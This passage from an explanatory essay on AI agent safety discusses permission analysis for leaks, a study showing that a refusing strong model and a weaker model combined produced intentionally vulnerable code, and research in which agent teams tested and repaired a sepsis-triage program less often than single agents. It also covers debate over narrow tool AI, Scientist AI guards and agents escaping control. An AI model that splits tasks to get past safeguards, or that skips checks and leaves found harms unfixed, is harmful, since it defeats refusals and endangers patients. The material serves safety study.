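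To concentrate on large risks, Parisel keeps an arrow only if the permissions involved are far enough apart in the organisation. This can hide the hospital's leak, because for agents that share files, the formula measures the distance between what U can write and what V can read. Here both are the same folder, so the distance is zero, and any threshold above zero removes the arrow. If the two agents could message each other, the formula would compare all their permissions and be more likely to reveal the problem.

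Parisel illustrates the method with an invented company that has ten agents, so nobody yet knows how many false alarms the method would raise in a real one. But the advice to repeat the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change is sound, and a hospital could do this by hand for a few agents.

### Combining models to get around their limits

Users can also combine models whose makers never intended them to work together. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether someone could obtain working programs with deliberate security flaws this way. Claude 3 Opus, a strong model at the time, refused such requests. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model with downloadable weights, usually accepted them but was not capable enough to write the programs.

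The researchers asked the strong model for an ordinary, secure program, then had the weak one add the flaw. The combination worked for 43% of 300 requests, while neither model alone exceeded about 3%. The strong model never did anything outside its limits. Another model judged whether the programs worked, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is too large for judging errors to explain.

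These models are now old, but the experiment's lesson for change control still applies. A product can become more dangerous when another company releases a model, even if the product's own software stays the same. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing combinations of models for as long as a model is in use.

### Why teams of agents checked less

Agents can also fail as a team even when nobody is misusing them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases for an average of no more than $1,000 per patient.

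Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between saving money and catching more cases. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would still cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but about one point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company therefore can't use a model's ability, or its behavior when working alone, to predict how safe a team of agents running that model will be.

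The agents mostly kept to their assigned parts. Fewer teams tested the complete program, and those that found harmful results were less likely to fix them. To estimate how much this mattered in the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues compared each arrangement with the ordinary team, then adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Extra left after allowing for checks and repairs |
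|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears in the last column, which suggests that the advantage came from more checking and repair. The calculation can't prove this, and the explanation was weaker for the news task. The safety document seems to work differently, by making each programmer more cautious.

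Peer review did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Combining a safety lead with a safety document worked best, although with one model it closed only part of the gap in the news task. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

The result is uncomfortable for anyone who uses narrow scopes to make agents safer, because each agent was right to stay within its task, yet the team overlooked a danger that a single agent would more often have dealt with. The safety lead in the experiment could also modify any file, which conflicts with least privilege. A safer version might let the lead read everything and stop a release but leave the repairs to others. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

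### Whether narrow systems can remain the norm

These problems bear on a long-running dispute about what kind of AI companies should build. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that many bounded services could together be as useful as one general agent, without any single system needing broad goals. One service might translate a contract, another check it and a third design new services when the existing ones fall short.

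Some evidence from 2025 favours this view. Belcak and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia argued that small specialised language models could handle much of the routine work inside agents, and estimated that such models could replace between 40% and 70% of the calls to large models in three open-source agent programs. These figures are estimates, not results from working replacements, and they concern only the parts of an agent. The complete agent could still do as wide a range of things as before. Narrow parts don't guarantee a safe whole, as the hospital's leaking folder and Srinivasan and colleagues' teams show.

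Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a different boundary in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He warns against systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence, and favours "tool AI" that lacks at least one of these. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, also supports tool AI. Michaud and colleagues, including Tegmark, add that acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills, so narrow tools should be less likely to escape human control.

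Waymo's cars, which act with great autonomy but can do little except drive, are good evidence that such a system can be useful. Weather forecasting is another success. In February 2025 Europe's main forecasting centre, ECMWF, put a specialised machine-learning model into regular operation alongside its physics-based one. But both fields have their own kind of data, and narrow models are harder to train for work that depends on broad skills. Michaud and colleagues themselves say that the most competent systems in any field are now general ones. That is true of most work with language and code, though not of driving or weather.

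Small models can also lose their lead quickly. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, presented a network with seven million parameters that solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. It beat several far larger language models. About two months later, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2 reached about 90%. The small network remained much cheaper to run, which may matter more to a company with one fixed task.

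Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would restrict what an AI does with its knowledge rather than how much it knows. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories about the world and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals and take no actions. It could also check another agent's actions, estimating the chance that each would cause harm and blocking those that were too risky.

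The case for Scientist AI still rests more on theory than on results. The permission checkers of 2026 are a partial precedent for the guard, and they often approved actions that broke rules they had not been given. A better estimate of harm would not supply those rules, so someone would still have to state the scope.

The essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that any of these restrictions will last. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern argues that agents, unlike tools, save the time and money spent waiting for a person to act on each answer, and can become more capable by choosing what to look up, calculate or try next. Gwern therefore expects users and makers who want better results to keep giving their tools more freedom.

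Evidence from 2025 supports the second advantage. The Chinese company Moonshot tested its model Kimi K2 Thinking on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The model answered 23.9% of them correctly on its own and 44.9% when it could search the web and use other tools over many steps. Claude Code usage supports the prediction about widening scope, since nearly half of its command-line users had let it run practically any command.

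But a system's scope doesn't always widen under pressure. Waymo kept operating its narrower service after California's regulator forced it off the state's freeways. Agents can also be useful without every permission, as ToolFence's narrow permissions barely reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed. Gwern's argument is therefore strong against systems that only answer questions, but much weaker against agents that choose their own steps but can use only the tools and data a task requires.
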